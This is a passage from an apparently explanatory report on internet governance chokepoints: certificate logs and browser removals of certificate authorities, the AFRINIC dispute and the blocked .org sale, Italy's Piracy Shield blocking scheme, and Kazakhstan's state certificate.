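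Under these rules, browsers would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's google.com certificate unless the intruder had logged it, and Google could have found a logged certificate within about a day. An intruder could still steal many passwords in a day, but the rules make a stolen signing key far less useful for long-term spying.

### What the logs miss

The first problem with public certificate logs is that someone has to check them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public resolver run by the internet company Cloudflare, without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which runs both a log and a service that warns customers about such certificates, learned of them only in September 2025, after outsiders noticed. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance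 of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explains that its alerts did not work for certificates issued for numerical addresses, that it had too many certificates to review by hand, and that it had left alerts off for some of its domains. Fina said it had made the certificates for internal tests, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused them.

The case also exposed a gap in enforcement. Cloudflare called the detection "a lucky one". Most software that makes encrypted DNS queries does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left these out of the logs and they would still have worked against some resolver users.

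A log's operator can also promise to add a certificate and never do so, or show one version of the log to website owners and another to everyone else. A browser could detect a missing certificate by asking the log for proof that it was added, but the request would tell the operator which site the user is visiting. For this reason and for efficiency, none of the browsers that Treitz could assess makes the check. Instead, some Chrome users agree to send Google a random sample of the timestamps they receive, and Google checks that the logs contain the corresponding certificates.

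Treitz used automated proofs to test whether this is enough to identify whoever is responsible for a false certificate. The system can do so without assuming that the log is honest, but only if it uses the samples. A rival proposal, in which browsers and other parties compare the versions of the log they have seen, did not remove the need for an honest log. The proofs concern a model of the system, and the remedy gives Google another job. But hiding a false certificate from Chrome users would now take a dishonest authority, at least two dishonest logs and some luck with the sampling.

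### Why Symantec took longer to remove

The logs also made it easier to gather evidence against an authority. Researchers found improper certificates from the American company Symantec in the logs, and a public post in January 2017 led to an investigation. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reported that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time about their security deficiencies. According to Terms.Law's *Google Will Reject Symantec's SSL Certificates* (2017), Google alleged that 30,000 certificates were improper, while Symantec admitted to 127.

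Symantec had about 30 per cent of the market. Removing it from browsers' trusted lists overnight would have triggered warnings on a large part of the web, and people who see too many warnings learn to ignore them. ENISA cites a New Zealand bank that accidentally let its certificate expire, and all but one of 300 users clicked past the warning. A browser maker that blocked so many sites would also have risked losing users to a more lenient rival.

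Google had originally proposed that Chrome start rejecting Symantec certificates in August 2017. After a long public debate, it postponed the first large step to April 2018, when Chrome rejected certificates issued before June 2016, and the last to October 2018, when Chrome rejected nearly all the rest. Symantec meanwhile agreed to sell the business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a 30 per cent stake. A month before the final date, Rowley (2018), writing for DigiCert, estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of the top million domains, or 10,000 to 20,000, still had certificates that would fail, despite more than a year's warning.

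Symantec got more time because of its size, but it still lost its certificate business. This weakens the idea that a large authority is too big to remove, although Google could wait safely because the problem was poor supervision. If an intruder had been signing false certificates in Symantec's name, any delay would have been unsafe.

### How cut-off dates spare existing sites

Chrome now usually removes an authority by setting a cut-off date. Certificates issued before that date keep working until they expire, and Chrome rejects those issued later. A website owner who hasn't already heard about the removal finds out when the old certificate needs replacing, and can then go to another authority.

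An authority could try to evade the cut-off by putting a false date on a new certificate, as authorities have done before. Chrome therefore uses timestamps from the logs, which the authority does not control. Closure's *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) explains that a certificate must carry at least one timestamp from before the cut-off to remain trusted. A log could in principle help an authority cheat, but Closure knew of no case. If an intruder steals a signing key, the browser maker can set the cut-off just before the theft. This would have been useful in 2011, when the only available remedy also disabled the certificates of DigiNotar's honest customers.

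Shorter certificate lifetimes helped too. Certificates had no maximum lifetime before 2012 and could last up to five years until 2018, so a removed authority could leave valid certificates behind for a long time. The limit later fell to 398 days, and the industry is reducing it in stages to 47 days by March 2029. Removals will take full effect sooner, but website owners will have less time to find a replacement authority.

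Google used cut-off dates for the American authority Entrust in 2024, and for Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock in 2025. Each time, it cited a record of broken rules and unkept promises to improve. 9to5Google reported that Entrust's customers included MoneyGram and the accounting firm EY. SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, predicted that removing Entrust would cause more disruption than intended, but Closure reported the following March that the removal had caused no unexpected warnings for users.

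The Spanish authority Firmaprofesional lost its place on Chrome's list in 2026 for a more technical reason. Since 15 June, Chrome has required each listed root to serve only websites. Firmaprofesional's root also covered seven intermediate authorities for other uses, such as timestamps and smartcard logins. None of the seven had issued a website certificate. But according to the company's public incident report, *Firmaprofesional* (clopez, 2026), it had twice confirmed that it would comply and had left three requests from Google unanswered. It accepted removal and moved its website business to DigiCert. At the end of August it still had 948 valid website certificates, which could remain in use until they expired. An outside commenter complained that this let the company wait for its certificates to expire without fixing the violation.

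| Authority | Main reason | Notice before the final cut-off | Certificates already in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar (2011) | Break-in and false certificates | Days | Stopped working |
| Symantec (2017) | Improper certificates and poor oversight | About 15 months from the agreed plan | Owners had to replace them |
| Entrust (2024) | Repeated rule-breaking | Four and a half months | Worked until expiry |
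| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock (2025) | Repeated rule-breaking | Two months | Worked until expiry |
| Firmaprofesional (2026) | Root not reserved for websites | Under three months | Worked until expiry |

Cut-off dates make removing a certificate authority less disruptive, which makes the threat of removal more believable. But they do not create new authorities to take the customers. DigiCert gained the business of both Symantec and Firmaprofesional, and each such transfer makes the remaining large authorities harder to replace. Removal is also a blunt sanction. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* argues that a choice between full trust and none hinders enforcement, because there is no smaller penalty for a smaller failure.

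### Where the power ended up

Certificate authorities can still sign a certificate for any website, but four root programs, run by Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft, largely decide whether browsers will accept it. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an authority to offer Chrome's users more value than risk. Google judges both, and the policy reserves its right to act "as it deems appropriate and at its sole discretion".

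The browser makers have firmer control than ICANN, which relies on resolver operators to follow its list. Google can send a new version of Chrome's list of trusted authorities straight to users' devices. Users and employers can still add an authority by hand, and Kazakhstan and Russia have asked citizens to install state certificates.

No browser maker controls every device. Apple's rules keep Google's list off iPhones, so a website that Chrome blocks on a laptop may open in Chrome on an iPhone. The programs can also disagree about which authorities to trust. Microsoft trusted Fina, while Apple, Google and Mozilla did not include it by default, so the false certificates for 1.1.1.1 posed no threat to people using those three companies' lists. Microsoft began blocking the certificates within about nine hours of Cloudflare's report, before Fina had revoked them all.

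Having four programs does little to protect an authority from any one of them, though, because few businesses will buy a certificate that fails in a major browser. The strictest of the large programs therefore tends to set the rules for everyone. When Google announced its cut-off for Firmaprofesional, the authority decided to ask the other browser makers to remove its root as well. Google will also allow each authority only two roots from September 2027, so DigiCert, one of the largest authorities, planned to move all its customers' new website certificates to two newer roots.

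### Should browser makers decide alone?

The main objection is that private companies, most of them American, make decisions that affect foreign businesses and governments, with no outside appeal. When Google removed Chunghwa Telecom, it told website owners to check the "issued by" field of their certificates for several names, including 行政院 (the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet). Google also has a business interest, because it sets rules for competitors of its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services.

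Google's defenders reply that the process is public and that the removed authorities had many chances to improve. Authorities must report their failures on an open bug tracker, where anyone can question them. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* describes the 2025 removals as accountability in practice, and argues that browser makers lose credibility when an authority they trust fails. According to Google's *Moving Forward, Together*, the company proposed a seven-year limit on how long a root could stay on its list, then extended it to fifteen years after authorities objected. The CA/Browser Forum, where authorities and browser makers write common rules, set the 47-day limit on certificate lifetimes by vote.

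The record supports those who defend Google's decisions to remove certificate authorities. Symantec and the authorities removed after it had all broken published rules, and Google gave them time to wind down. The record is less reassuring about Google's power to make such decisions. Google can hear objections and still overrule them, and a standard that weighs an authority's value against its risk would not prevent a worse decision later.

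In 2021 the European Commission proposed limiting browser makers' power over website certificates by amending the EU's digital identity regulation. Article 45 would require browsers to recognise "qualified" certificates, which state the legal identity of a site's owner and come from authorities that national governments supervise. Supporters wanted people to be able to see which company was behind a website, and did not want American browser makers to decide which European certificates to accept.

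In November 2023 hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the plan. They feared that a government could order a certificate authority under its supervision to sign false certificates, and that browser makers would not be free to remove that authority from their trusted lists. Because an authority in one member country could vouch for websites in all the others, the weakest-link problem would then apply to states as well as companies.

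The final law, Regulation 2024/1183, kept the duty to recognise these certificates but softened it. Its preamble leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure and encrypt web traffic. On one reading, a browser only has to display the owner's identity from a qualified certificate and can use a separate certificate from its own list for encryption. If a browser maker has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity, the law also lets it act against particular certificates first and then explain itself to the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the authority's qualified status in place, the supervisor can ask the browser maker to lift the measures.

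DigiNotar's history supports the critics on who should act first. The Dutch telecoms regulator ended DigiNotar's registration as an issuer of qualified electronic signatures on 14 September 2011, eleven days after the government had withdrawn its trust. A browser that had to wait for the regulator would have left its users exposed. The final law avoids this by allowing emergency action, but it is less clear about the slower cases that now make up most removals. Google described the conduct of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock as "a loss of integrity", close to the wording of the EU exception, although the exception concerns certificates and Google was describing companies. Firmaprofesional would be harder to fit under the exception, because nobody had broken into it and its seven intermediate authorities had issued no website certificates. If the duty to recognise certificates extended to encryption,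 a browser maker might have to keep trusting such an authority until something worse happened. Letting authorities appeal to an independent body, with the removal in force during the appeal, would give them a hearing at less risk to users.

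## Registries under pressure: AFRINIC and the sale of .org

A registry keeps the authoritative record of who holds which domain names or internet addresses. The Public Interest Registry, which ICANN's root list shows as the operator of .org, keeps the database of every .org name. Five regional registries keep similar records for numerical addresses. AFRINIC, the registry for Africa, has spent years in court against one of its members, which now wants to dissolve it. A private equity firm nearly bought the .org registry in 2020.

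### Why registries are worth capturing

Like the DNS root, a registry is a natural monopoly because its record is useful only if everyone relies on the same one. Leaving is also hard for customers. A charity that gives up its .org name breaks every link to its site, and whoever registers the name next can receive its email. The registry's owner can therefore raise prices without losing many existing customers. In 2020 there were about 10.5 million .org names, so raising the annual wholesale price by a dollar would have brought in about $10.5 million more a year if every customer stayed. The Public Interest Registry's total revenue in 2018 was nearly $95 million, according to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020).

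The older internet addressing standard, IPv4, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and this scarcity makes them valuable. Its successor, IPv6, has plenty, but some systems still don't support it, so networks buy and lease IPv4 addresses. AFRINIC was the last regional registry to run low, reaching its final reserve of about 16 million addresses in 2017. Two years later, the researcher Ronald Guilmette and the South African news site MyBroadband accused a senior AFRINIC employee of stealing 4.1 million addresses.

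### The dispute over six million addresses

AFRINIC is a non-profit company in Mauritius. Its roughly 2,400 members, many of them network operators, elect its board. Starting in 2013, it allocated four blocks totaling 6,291,456 IPv4 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company controlled by the businessman Lu Heng, according to CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa’s Internet Registry*. That is about eight times the 783,872 addresses AFRINIC had available in 2026, not counting 3 million it had recovered and could reallocate.

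New Sentinel's *Litigation between the African Network Information Centre (AFRINIC) and Cloud Innovation* gives AFRINIC's account of the dispute. AFRINIC says it allocated the addresses to meet needs in the region that Cloud Innovation had described, under a contract that governs their use. In June 2020 it told the company that it was in breach and asked for an explanation. In March 2021 it began the contract's enforcement procedure, and Cloud Innovation sued.

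Cloud Innovation maintains that it acquired the addresses legitimately and is entitled to keep them. Lu also disputes the authority behind registry rules. In CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, he argues that people affected by a decision have a claim to be heard, but that attending a meeting gives them no mandate to bind others. He notes that sessions at one ICANN conference averaged 47 in-person attendees. His argument is a fair challenge to policies adopted at such meetings, but it is weaker against a contract that his company signed.

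In November 2026 CircleID's *More Than 80% of AfriNIC Addresses* reported measurements linking Cloud Innovation to 81 per cent of the AFRINIC IPv4 addresses detected outside Africa. The figure supports the suspicion that networks elsewhere are using addresses allocated for African needs. Whether that breaches the contract depends on what the contract and AFRINIC's policies allowed.

Much of the commentary on the dispute comes from parties with a stake in it. Lu writes about it himself, and the news site BTW Media favours his company's side. ICANN has opposed Cloud Innovation in court. ISPA, the association of South African internet providers, is a source for much of what follows about the 2025 election and was among those that objected to the vote.

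### Frozen accounts and a receiver

AFRINIC won an early judgment on 7 July 2021. Later that month, Cloud Innovation obtained a court order freezing AFRINIC's money at two banks. The freeze lasted until 15 October, when the court declared the order void. AFRINIC's *Court Cases* lists 59 cases between June 2020 and October 2023. Cloud Innovation brought more than half of them, including a claim for $1.8 billion and a failed attempt to seize 6.9 million unused addresses.

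The company lost or withdrew many of these cases but kept its addresses while they went on. It also won some rulings. In *Update on ruling by Supreme Court of Mauritius*, a message to a European network operators' mailing list, the company reported that a judge had found it was not a vexatious litigant and had let its case against AFRINIC go to trial.

By 2022 AFRINIC's board had too few members to act, and the remaining staff could not get a new chief executive appointed. In March 2023 Cloud Innovation, whose lawsuits had helped to paralyse AFRINIC, asked the Supreme Court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who runs a company under the court's supervision. The court granted the application that September, putting a receiver in charge of AFRINIC to protect its assets and organise an election for a new board.

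### The annulled election of 2025

Before the election scheduled for June 2025, the Mauritian company register listed Cloud Innovation as a "registered member", a category that AFRINIC's rules associate with directors. ICANN asked the court to order a public correction and to replace the committee vetting the candidates, because two members of that committee had earlier supported the company's registration. AFRINIC and its receiver agreed to publish the correction. On 19 June the judge ruled that ICANN had no standing because it was not a member. The ruling, published by AFRINIC (2025), left the committee in place.

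The Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AfriNIC's Governance Turmoil* (2025) called ICANN's intervention an overreach. It also accused Lu's advocacy group of trying to sway, and sometimes buy, votes. It predicted that the members would get a free and fair election.

The election broke down four days after the ruling. According to ISPA's *July 2025 AFRINIC crisis meeting* (2025), one party claimed to hold powers of attorney to vote for nearly half of AFRINIC's members. A Mauritian member that came to vote in person found that someone else was already voting on its behalf. Several parties complained to the police, and on 25 June the receiver annulled the election.

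BTW Media described the annulment as throwing out valid votes over a single unverified proxy. ISPA gave only one specific example of a false proxy, so the extent of the fraud is uncertain. But when one party claims nearly half the votes, even a modest share of false proxies could change the result, so the receiver had good reason to start again. A different vetting committee would not have stopped the misuse of powers of attorney, so the election's collapse did not vindicate ICANN's request.

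For the next attempt, AFRINIC banned proxies and moved all voting online. It also planned to publish the name of each member's chosen voter in advance so that members could object. Members elected eight directors in September 2025. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, had endorsed seven of them, according to Briefly's *AFRINIC has elected a board. Now the hard work begins*. The endorsements show that governments had an interest in who won, but they do not give governments control of the board.

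### Where AFRINIC stands in late 2026

The new board still shares power with the receiver. An application to end the receivership went to court in October 2025, and Cloud Innovation objected. The receiver was still in office over a year later, according to *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register* (Nkosi, 2026). AFRINIC complains that the company also opposes new address allocations and any change to the bylaws, and that the litigation has cost millions of dollars in legal fees.

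Cloud Innovation petitioned the court to dissolve AFRINIC in July 2025. According to BTW Media, it argued that the registry was beyond reform and that the European or North American registry should take over. ISPA feared that liquidation would tie up AFRINIC's unassigned addresses and force African operators to lease from brokers. The prime minister of Mauritius then made AFRINIC a "declared company", which shields it from dissolution during a government investigation. The petition may return to court in February 2027, according to an unnamed judge whom CircleID interviewed, but no published order confirms the date.

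The two sides are also fighting again over the company register, which company law uses to decide who can vote and appoint directors. An entry dated 9 October 2026 lists Cloud Innovation as a member, and the receiver has demanded its removal. The company relies on a court order of 11 June 2025 that directed AFRINIC to add it to the register. AFRINIC relies on a ruling eight days later, in which the judge described the company as simply a "resource member", the ordinary category for holders of addresses. In CircleID's *AFRINIC, Member Rights and Executive Interference*, Lu concedes that the earlier "registered member" listing was wrong and gave his company no board seat. He insists that it is still a member under company law, and that AFRINIC's leaders cannot deny this because they owe their positions to a receivership that Cloud Innovation requested as a member.

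Meanwhile, AFRINIC has resumed its ordinary work. Members discussed address policy in Cape Town in November 2026 (Tredger, 2026, *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*), and a new chief executive is due to start on 1 January 2027. A proposed constitution is meant to make the registry harder for outsiders or its own leaders to capture.

### The attempt to buy .org

In 2002 ICANN chose the Internet Society to run .org, and the society created the non-profit Public Interest Registry to do it. In April 2019 ICANN proposed removing the cap on .org prices. It received 3,252 public comments against the proposal and 6 in favor, according to IP Twins' *ORG* (2020), but ICANN removed the cap.

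On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it was selling the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. Murphy (2020) put the price at $1.13 billion. The timing aroused suspicion because lifting the price cap had made .org potentially more profitable. The timing does not establish that ICANN was acting for the buyer, and ICANN later blocked the sale.

The sale would have given the Internet Society an endowment of about $1 billion to replace the registry's yearly payments, which exceeded $48 million in 2018. The registry would have become a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Its customers worried about higher prices, censorship and the use of their data, and 824 non-profits signed a letter of protest.

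Ethos offered to limit price increases until June 2027 and to create a council that could veto changes to the registry's policies on free expression and user data. ICANN's board pointed out that the registry's own directors would have to approve the council's members, so the new owners could control the body meant to restrain them. The board also objected to having to enforce these promises itself, when the registry's non-profit status already provided similar protection.

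### How ICANN came to refuse

The registry's contract required ICANN's written approval for a change of control, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold. ICANN in turn answered to California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, who supervised charities in the state. On 15 April 2020, in *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (Becerra, 2020), he urged ICANN to reject the sale. He argued that Ethos had no track record and had not explained which new services would pay for the debt, and that a failure would harm organisations such as the Red Cross. He also cited the price-cap comments as a sign that ICANN was no longer listening to the public, and promised to take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits.

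Domain Name Wire reported that ICANN's board had been ready to decide that week and abruptly dropped the item after the letter. The board rejected the sale on 30 April, citing the debt, the secrecy about investors and the loss of non-profit protections. It said the letter was one factor but did not determine the outcome. The delay suggests the letter mattered a good deal, but ICANN had been questioning the registry about the deal since December, and nobody outside the board knows how it would have voted without the letter. Ethos called the decision a "dangerous precedent". ICANN left the registry free to apply again and did not rule out for-profit ownership in principle.

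### Why the veto worked and the contract did not

Both registries' rules rested on contracts, but delay favoured different sides in the two disputes. It favoured ICANN in the .org sale, which needed ICANN's consent, because Ethos would have had to sue without owning .org. In the AFRINIC dispute it favoured Cloud Innovation, which already had the addresses AFRINIC was trying to take back and could keep them while it sued. Cloud Innovation could therefore stop AFRINIC from enforcing its rules without capturing the registry.

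An outside veto also needs a legal basis. ICANN's contract allowed it to veto the sale of .org, but ICANN had no standing in the case over AFRINIC's election. AFRINIC's members also didn't protect the registry well at first. Elections failed when one party could collect proxies for nearly half the votes, and worked better once AFRINIC banned proxies. Even then, the elected board could not end the receivership without the court.

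Public comments did not stop ICANN from removing the .org price cap in 2019, but they helped to stop the sale a year later. The objections were similar, but in 2020 ICANN needed reasons to refuse consent, and California's attorney general, who had legal power over ICANN, had taken up the objections. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Stakeholder Feedback and AG Intervention Halt the Sale of .ORG* (2020) credits both the public and the attorney general, which seems right.

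State law was decisive in both cases, but it was not always a safeguard. California's charity law gave Becerra leverage over ICANN. Mauritian law let a single member freeze AFRINIC's accounts, and later let the government shield AFRINIC from that member's petition. Officials with this kind of legal power could also use it for worse ends, and political pressure over chip export licences creates the same danger.

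### Who can overrule ICANN?

The value of ICANN's veto depends on the checks on ICANN. Its bylaws allow parties to challenge its decisions before an independent review panel. In CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, Sophia Bekele argues that winning a review achieves little. Her company, DotConnectAfrica, applied to run .africa and won its review in 2015, when the panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws, but it never got the domain. Afilias won a similar ruling over .web and did not get that domain either. Its successor brought a second case, in which ICANN argued that the panel had no power to order the steps that would have delivered .web. The company withdrew in July 2026.

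Bekele has an obvious interest in the argument, and a finding that ICANN broke its rules does not prove that the complainant deserved the domain. A panel might reasonably order ICANN to decide again instead of awarding the domain. But if ICANN can lose a review and leave the result unchanged, it has little reason to follow its own rules. A buyer with a good case for taking over a registry would have the same trouble overturning a refusal, as would customers trying to overturn an approval.

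## Website blocking and national substitutes in Italy, Kazakhstan and Russia

People who object to how someone runs a chokepoint can try to take it over, as in the fights over AFRINIC and .org, or go around it. In Italy, viewers of pirated football get around a national blocking system by changing one setting on their devices. Kazakhstan told citizens to install a government certificate that would have let it read their encrypted traffic. Russia built its own domain name system and certificate authority so that foreign organisations could not take these services away.

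### How Piracy Shield blocks a stream

Piracy Shield is a platform on which copyright holders report illegal broadcasts, which Italian internet providers must then block within 30 minutes. The deadline is short because a live match loses most of its value when it ends. Parliament unanimously approved the law behind the platform in July 2023, and the communications regulator, AGCOM, has run it since February 2024. SP Tech, an arm of the law firm that represents Italy's top football league, donated the software, according to Nemeroff and Terrell in *Standing up for the open Internet*. They write for Cloudflare, which is fighting the scheme in court.

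A block takes three steps:

1. A rights holder finds an illegal stream and submits its domain name, its internet address or both, along with evidence.
2. The platform stores the evidence and passes the request to internet providers. Neither AGCOM nor the providers check it first. The rights holder is legally responsible for its accuracy.
3. To block a domain name, a provider sets its resolver to give no answer or a false one. To block an address, it drops all traffic to and from that address.

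AGCOM does not publish its blocklist. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, reconstructs most of it from a copy leaked online and checks the entries against two websites, one of them AGCOM's own, that show whether a domain name or IP address is on the list. Between February 2024 and June 2025, rights holders filed 3,782 requests, about two-thirds of them at weekends, covering 42,654 domain names and 10,918 IP addresses.

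In June 2025, long after the matches were over, providers were still blocking 98.6 per cent of the addresses. AGCOM had released more than half of the domain names, but probably to make room for new ones, because the platform originally had space for only 18,000.

### Why blocks hit unrelated websites

Hosting companies often put many websites on one address. The server uses the name in a request to tell which site the visitor wants, but a network that blocks the address drops requests for all of them before they reach the server. Companies also reuse addresses. Prado, who worked on the study with Sommese, explains that because the blocks are almost indefinite, blocking one pirate stream can later take down a new customer's website. At least 453 of the addresses went onto the leasing market after AGCOM had blocked them, and AGCOM had released only two of them.

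The first large mistake came in February 2024, when a block on one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. The platform then had no procedure for lifting a block. On 19 October that year, a rights holder reported drive.usercontent.google.com, a name that Google Drive and YouTube depend on. Both services failed for several hours, and some users had trouble the next day because resolvers had stored the false answer. This failure came from a wrongly reported name that nobody was required to check, rather than from a shared address.

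Smaller mistakes lasted much longer. Sommese and colleagues found 7,114 unreported domain names that depended on something blocked. They checked the 1,931 that still had a working website and classed 510 as unrelated to streaming and 617 as streaming sites, but could not classify the rest. Blocks on 131 addresses accounted for 508 of the 510 unrelated sites. Another 665 unrelated sites had been affected by blocking in the past. The average disruption lasted about 320 days.

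The count of 510 is a minimum, because the researchers could not see every website and did not count damage to services such as email. But it does not measure how much Italians lost. Only nine of the 510 sites were Italian, and some of those, including a car mechanic's and a nunnery's, still worked because only one of their two name servers was on a blocked address. Most of the others probably had few Italian visitors. The mistaken blocks on Cloudflare and Google were much shorter but almost certainly affected far more people.

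The owners of blocked sites often don't know why their sites have stopped working. A Portuguese hosting company rented an IP address in Germany that was already on Italy's blocklist. The block disrupted 325 domain names for 16 days in May 2024. The company noticed only when it lost email contact with Italian customers, and it asked for a new address without learning why the old one had failed. Telecom Italia had a similar problem when the blocking platform blocked the address of the page that tells visitors a site is blocked.

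A 2024 amendment lets owners ask AGCOM to lift a block, which can take up to five days, and in 2025 AGCOM opened a website for checking individual names and addresses. Neither measure helps much when the owner, such as a shop in Albania, has never heard of Piracy Shield. ISOC Italia (2026), the Italian branch of the Internet Society, calls the safeguards for people affected by blocks entirely insufficient.

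The lack of checks also creates a security risk. Sommese and colleagues warn that a hostile outsider with access to the platform could make providers block critical national services. AGCOM keeps a list of names and addresses that nobody may block, but the list may be incomplete because even the operators of critical services often don't know everything their systems depend on.

### Who gets around a block

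A resolver can withhold a website's address only from people who use that resolver. The blocked website is still online, so a customer can open it by switching to a resolver outside the scheme. Blocking the address itself works whichever resolver the customer uses, but it fails against a virtual private network (VPN), which relays traffic through another computer, because the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. Italy's address blocks are therefore harder to avoid than its name blocks, but they are less precise because they also block other websites that share the address.

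Streamers can also move to new addresses. Sommese and colleagues found that 4,039 of 6,630 blocked domain names later pointed to at least one address that was not on the list. Some of these changes may have been routine, since websites change hosts for many reasons. But about half of the blocked addresses no longer responded, which suggests that many streamers had left them.

Blocking can also be patchy when users do nothing to avoid it. After the European Union banned Russian state media in 2022, each internet provider had to carry out the ban itself. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) tested resolvers across the EU and found that blocking varied widely between providers. Even for the first outlets on the list, only 45 per cent of the test points received at least one blocked response.

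### Does partial blocking reduce piracy?

A block that a determined user can get around in a few minutes may still stop less determined users. The best evidence comes from Britain, where courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, a large pirate site, in 2012 and many more sites later. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2019) found that blocking The Pirate Bay alone did not increase the use of legal services. Its users went to other pirate sites or to VPNs. But when providers blocked 19 sites at once, the sites' former users increased their use of paid legal streaming by an average of 12 per cent compared with people who had not used the sites, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *The Effectiveness of Site Blocking as an Anti-Piracy Strategy*. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the time it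 takes to find another source and learn how to use it.

Research from other countries is mixed. Complete Music Update's *New study says web-blocking drives people from piracy to legit sites* (2024) reports that legal consumption rose by 8.1 and 3.1 per cent after two rounds of blocking in India and by 5.2 per cent in Brazil, although people also visited more of the pirate sites that remained open. TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Decreases Internet Traffic, Research Finds* describes a study of BitTorrent users in which some households gave up piracy and others learned to avoid the blocks, with no significant change in legal consumption. These results suggest that broad blocking reduces casual piracy, but that many of the people it deters don't become paying customers.

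There is less evidence about Piracy Shield itself. TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield May Reduce Illegal Sports Streaming, Traffic Analysis Suggests* reported that University of Padua researchers analysed traffic through one network hub in 2024 and concluded that the scheme had "some effectiveness". They could not estimate the size of the effect, and suspected pirate traffic was at times as heavy as legal traffic. TorrentFreak's later *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* described a limited effect on piracy rates and rising estimates of the damage to sports rights holders. The number of blocked sites does not show whether the scheme works, because a growing list could mean that the platform is catching more pirates or that pirates keep moving to new sites.

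Piracy Shield probably deters some casual viewers, but the gain looks small beside the documented harm. Much of that harm is avoidable. Sommese and colleagues recommend that AGCOM stop blocking addresses and block domain names only during matches. People who have changed resolvers could evade these blocks more easily, but ending the blocks after each match would lose little, since blocking a football stream has little use by then. France long limited its blocks to a set period and had the regulator verify them, and it received few complaints about unrelated sites being blocked.

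### The dispute with Cloudflare

Italy has instead tried to close the gaps by extending the scheme to more companies. The 2024 amendment covers VPN and public resolver providers anywhere in the world. It also allows blocks on addresses that people use "predominantly" for piracy, without defining the word. In March 2025 AGCOM added live films and television series to the scheme.

Cloudflare runs the public resolver 1.1.1.1, which Italians can switch to, and carries traffic for many websites, including about 70 per cent of the pirate sites that AGCOM targets. In February 2025 AGCOM ordered it to block the listed names and addresses. Cloudflare refused, saying that filtering billions of daily queries would slow its resolver for users worldwide. AGCOM replied that the company had the expertise to comply and fined it €14.2 million, or 1 per cent of its global revenue, as TorrentFreak's *Italy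 Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites* reported. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said the company might remove its servers from Italian cities and withdraw the free security services it was providing for the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina.

Cloudflare's technical argument is weak, since Google's public resolver has already begun to comply, but its complaint about procedure is much stronger. Nemeroff and Terrell object that private companies decide what to block without involving a judge or warning the site's owner. They say that the European Commission criticised the lack of oversight in a June 2025 letter, and that an Italian court ordered AGCOM to hand over the records behind its blocking orders, but AGCOM offered only a supervised inspection of some of them in Naples. Cloudflare also disputes the size of the fine, arguing that the law caps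 it at 2 per cent of the company's Italian revenue, or about €140,000.

The administrative court for Lazio rejected all of Cloudflare's claims. The press reported the judgment in mid-July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* (2026) dates it to 24 June. According to Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM*, the company had argued, among other things, that its European seat is in Portugal and only the Portuguese regulator could give it orders. Cloudflare told Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor that it would appeal. It also lost in France that month, when the highest administrative court upheld an order to block sites under the EU's sanctions on Russia. EU DisinfoLab (2026) considers that ruling important because it lets regulators enforce sanctions through infrastructure companies as well as publishers and platforms.

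Piracy Shield's blocklist is still growing. AGCOM counted 65,000 blocked domain names and 14,000 addresses when it announced the fine in January 2026. By October the totals had passed 121,000 and 20,000, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026). The authorities had also fined 3,359 viewers by the end of August, according to Zazoom's *Pirateria audiovisiva in due anni oscurati 139mila siti e multati 3.359 utenti* (2026).

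AGCOM's leaders disagree about the scheme. Commissioner Massimiliano Capitanio welcomed the July judgment as confirmation that Piracy Shield is lawful. Another commissioner, Elisa Giomi, had called for its suspension after the big mistakes. *Piracy Shield, la commissaria AGCOM smonta i numeri* (Vitale, 2026) reports that the official figures were attacked from inside AGCOM again in June 2026. Other countries may copy the scheme anyway. The European Commission took comments on live-event piracy and other copyright questions until 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

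### Kazakhstan's government certificate

Italy wants to block access to certain sites, while Kazakhstan wanted to monitor what people did on sites they could still reach. But intercepting encrypted traffic without a trusted certificate would have triggered browser warnings.

Kazakhstan's government tried to solve this by instructing citizens to add a state certificate authority to the trusted list on their own devices. The state could then sign a certificate for any website, decrypt the traffic, read it, encrypt it again and send it on without the browser showing a warning. This would have given the state the same power that DigiNotar's intruder had gained by theft.

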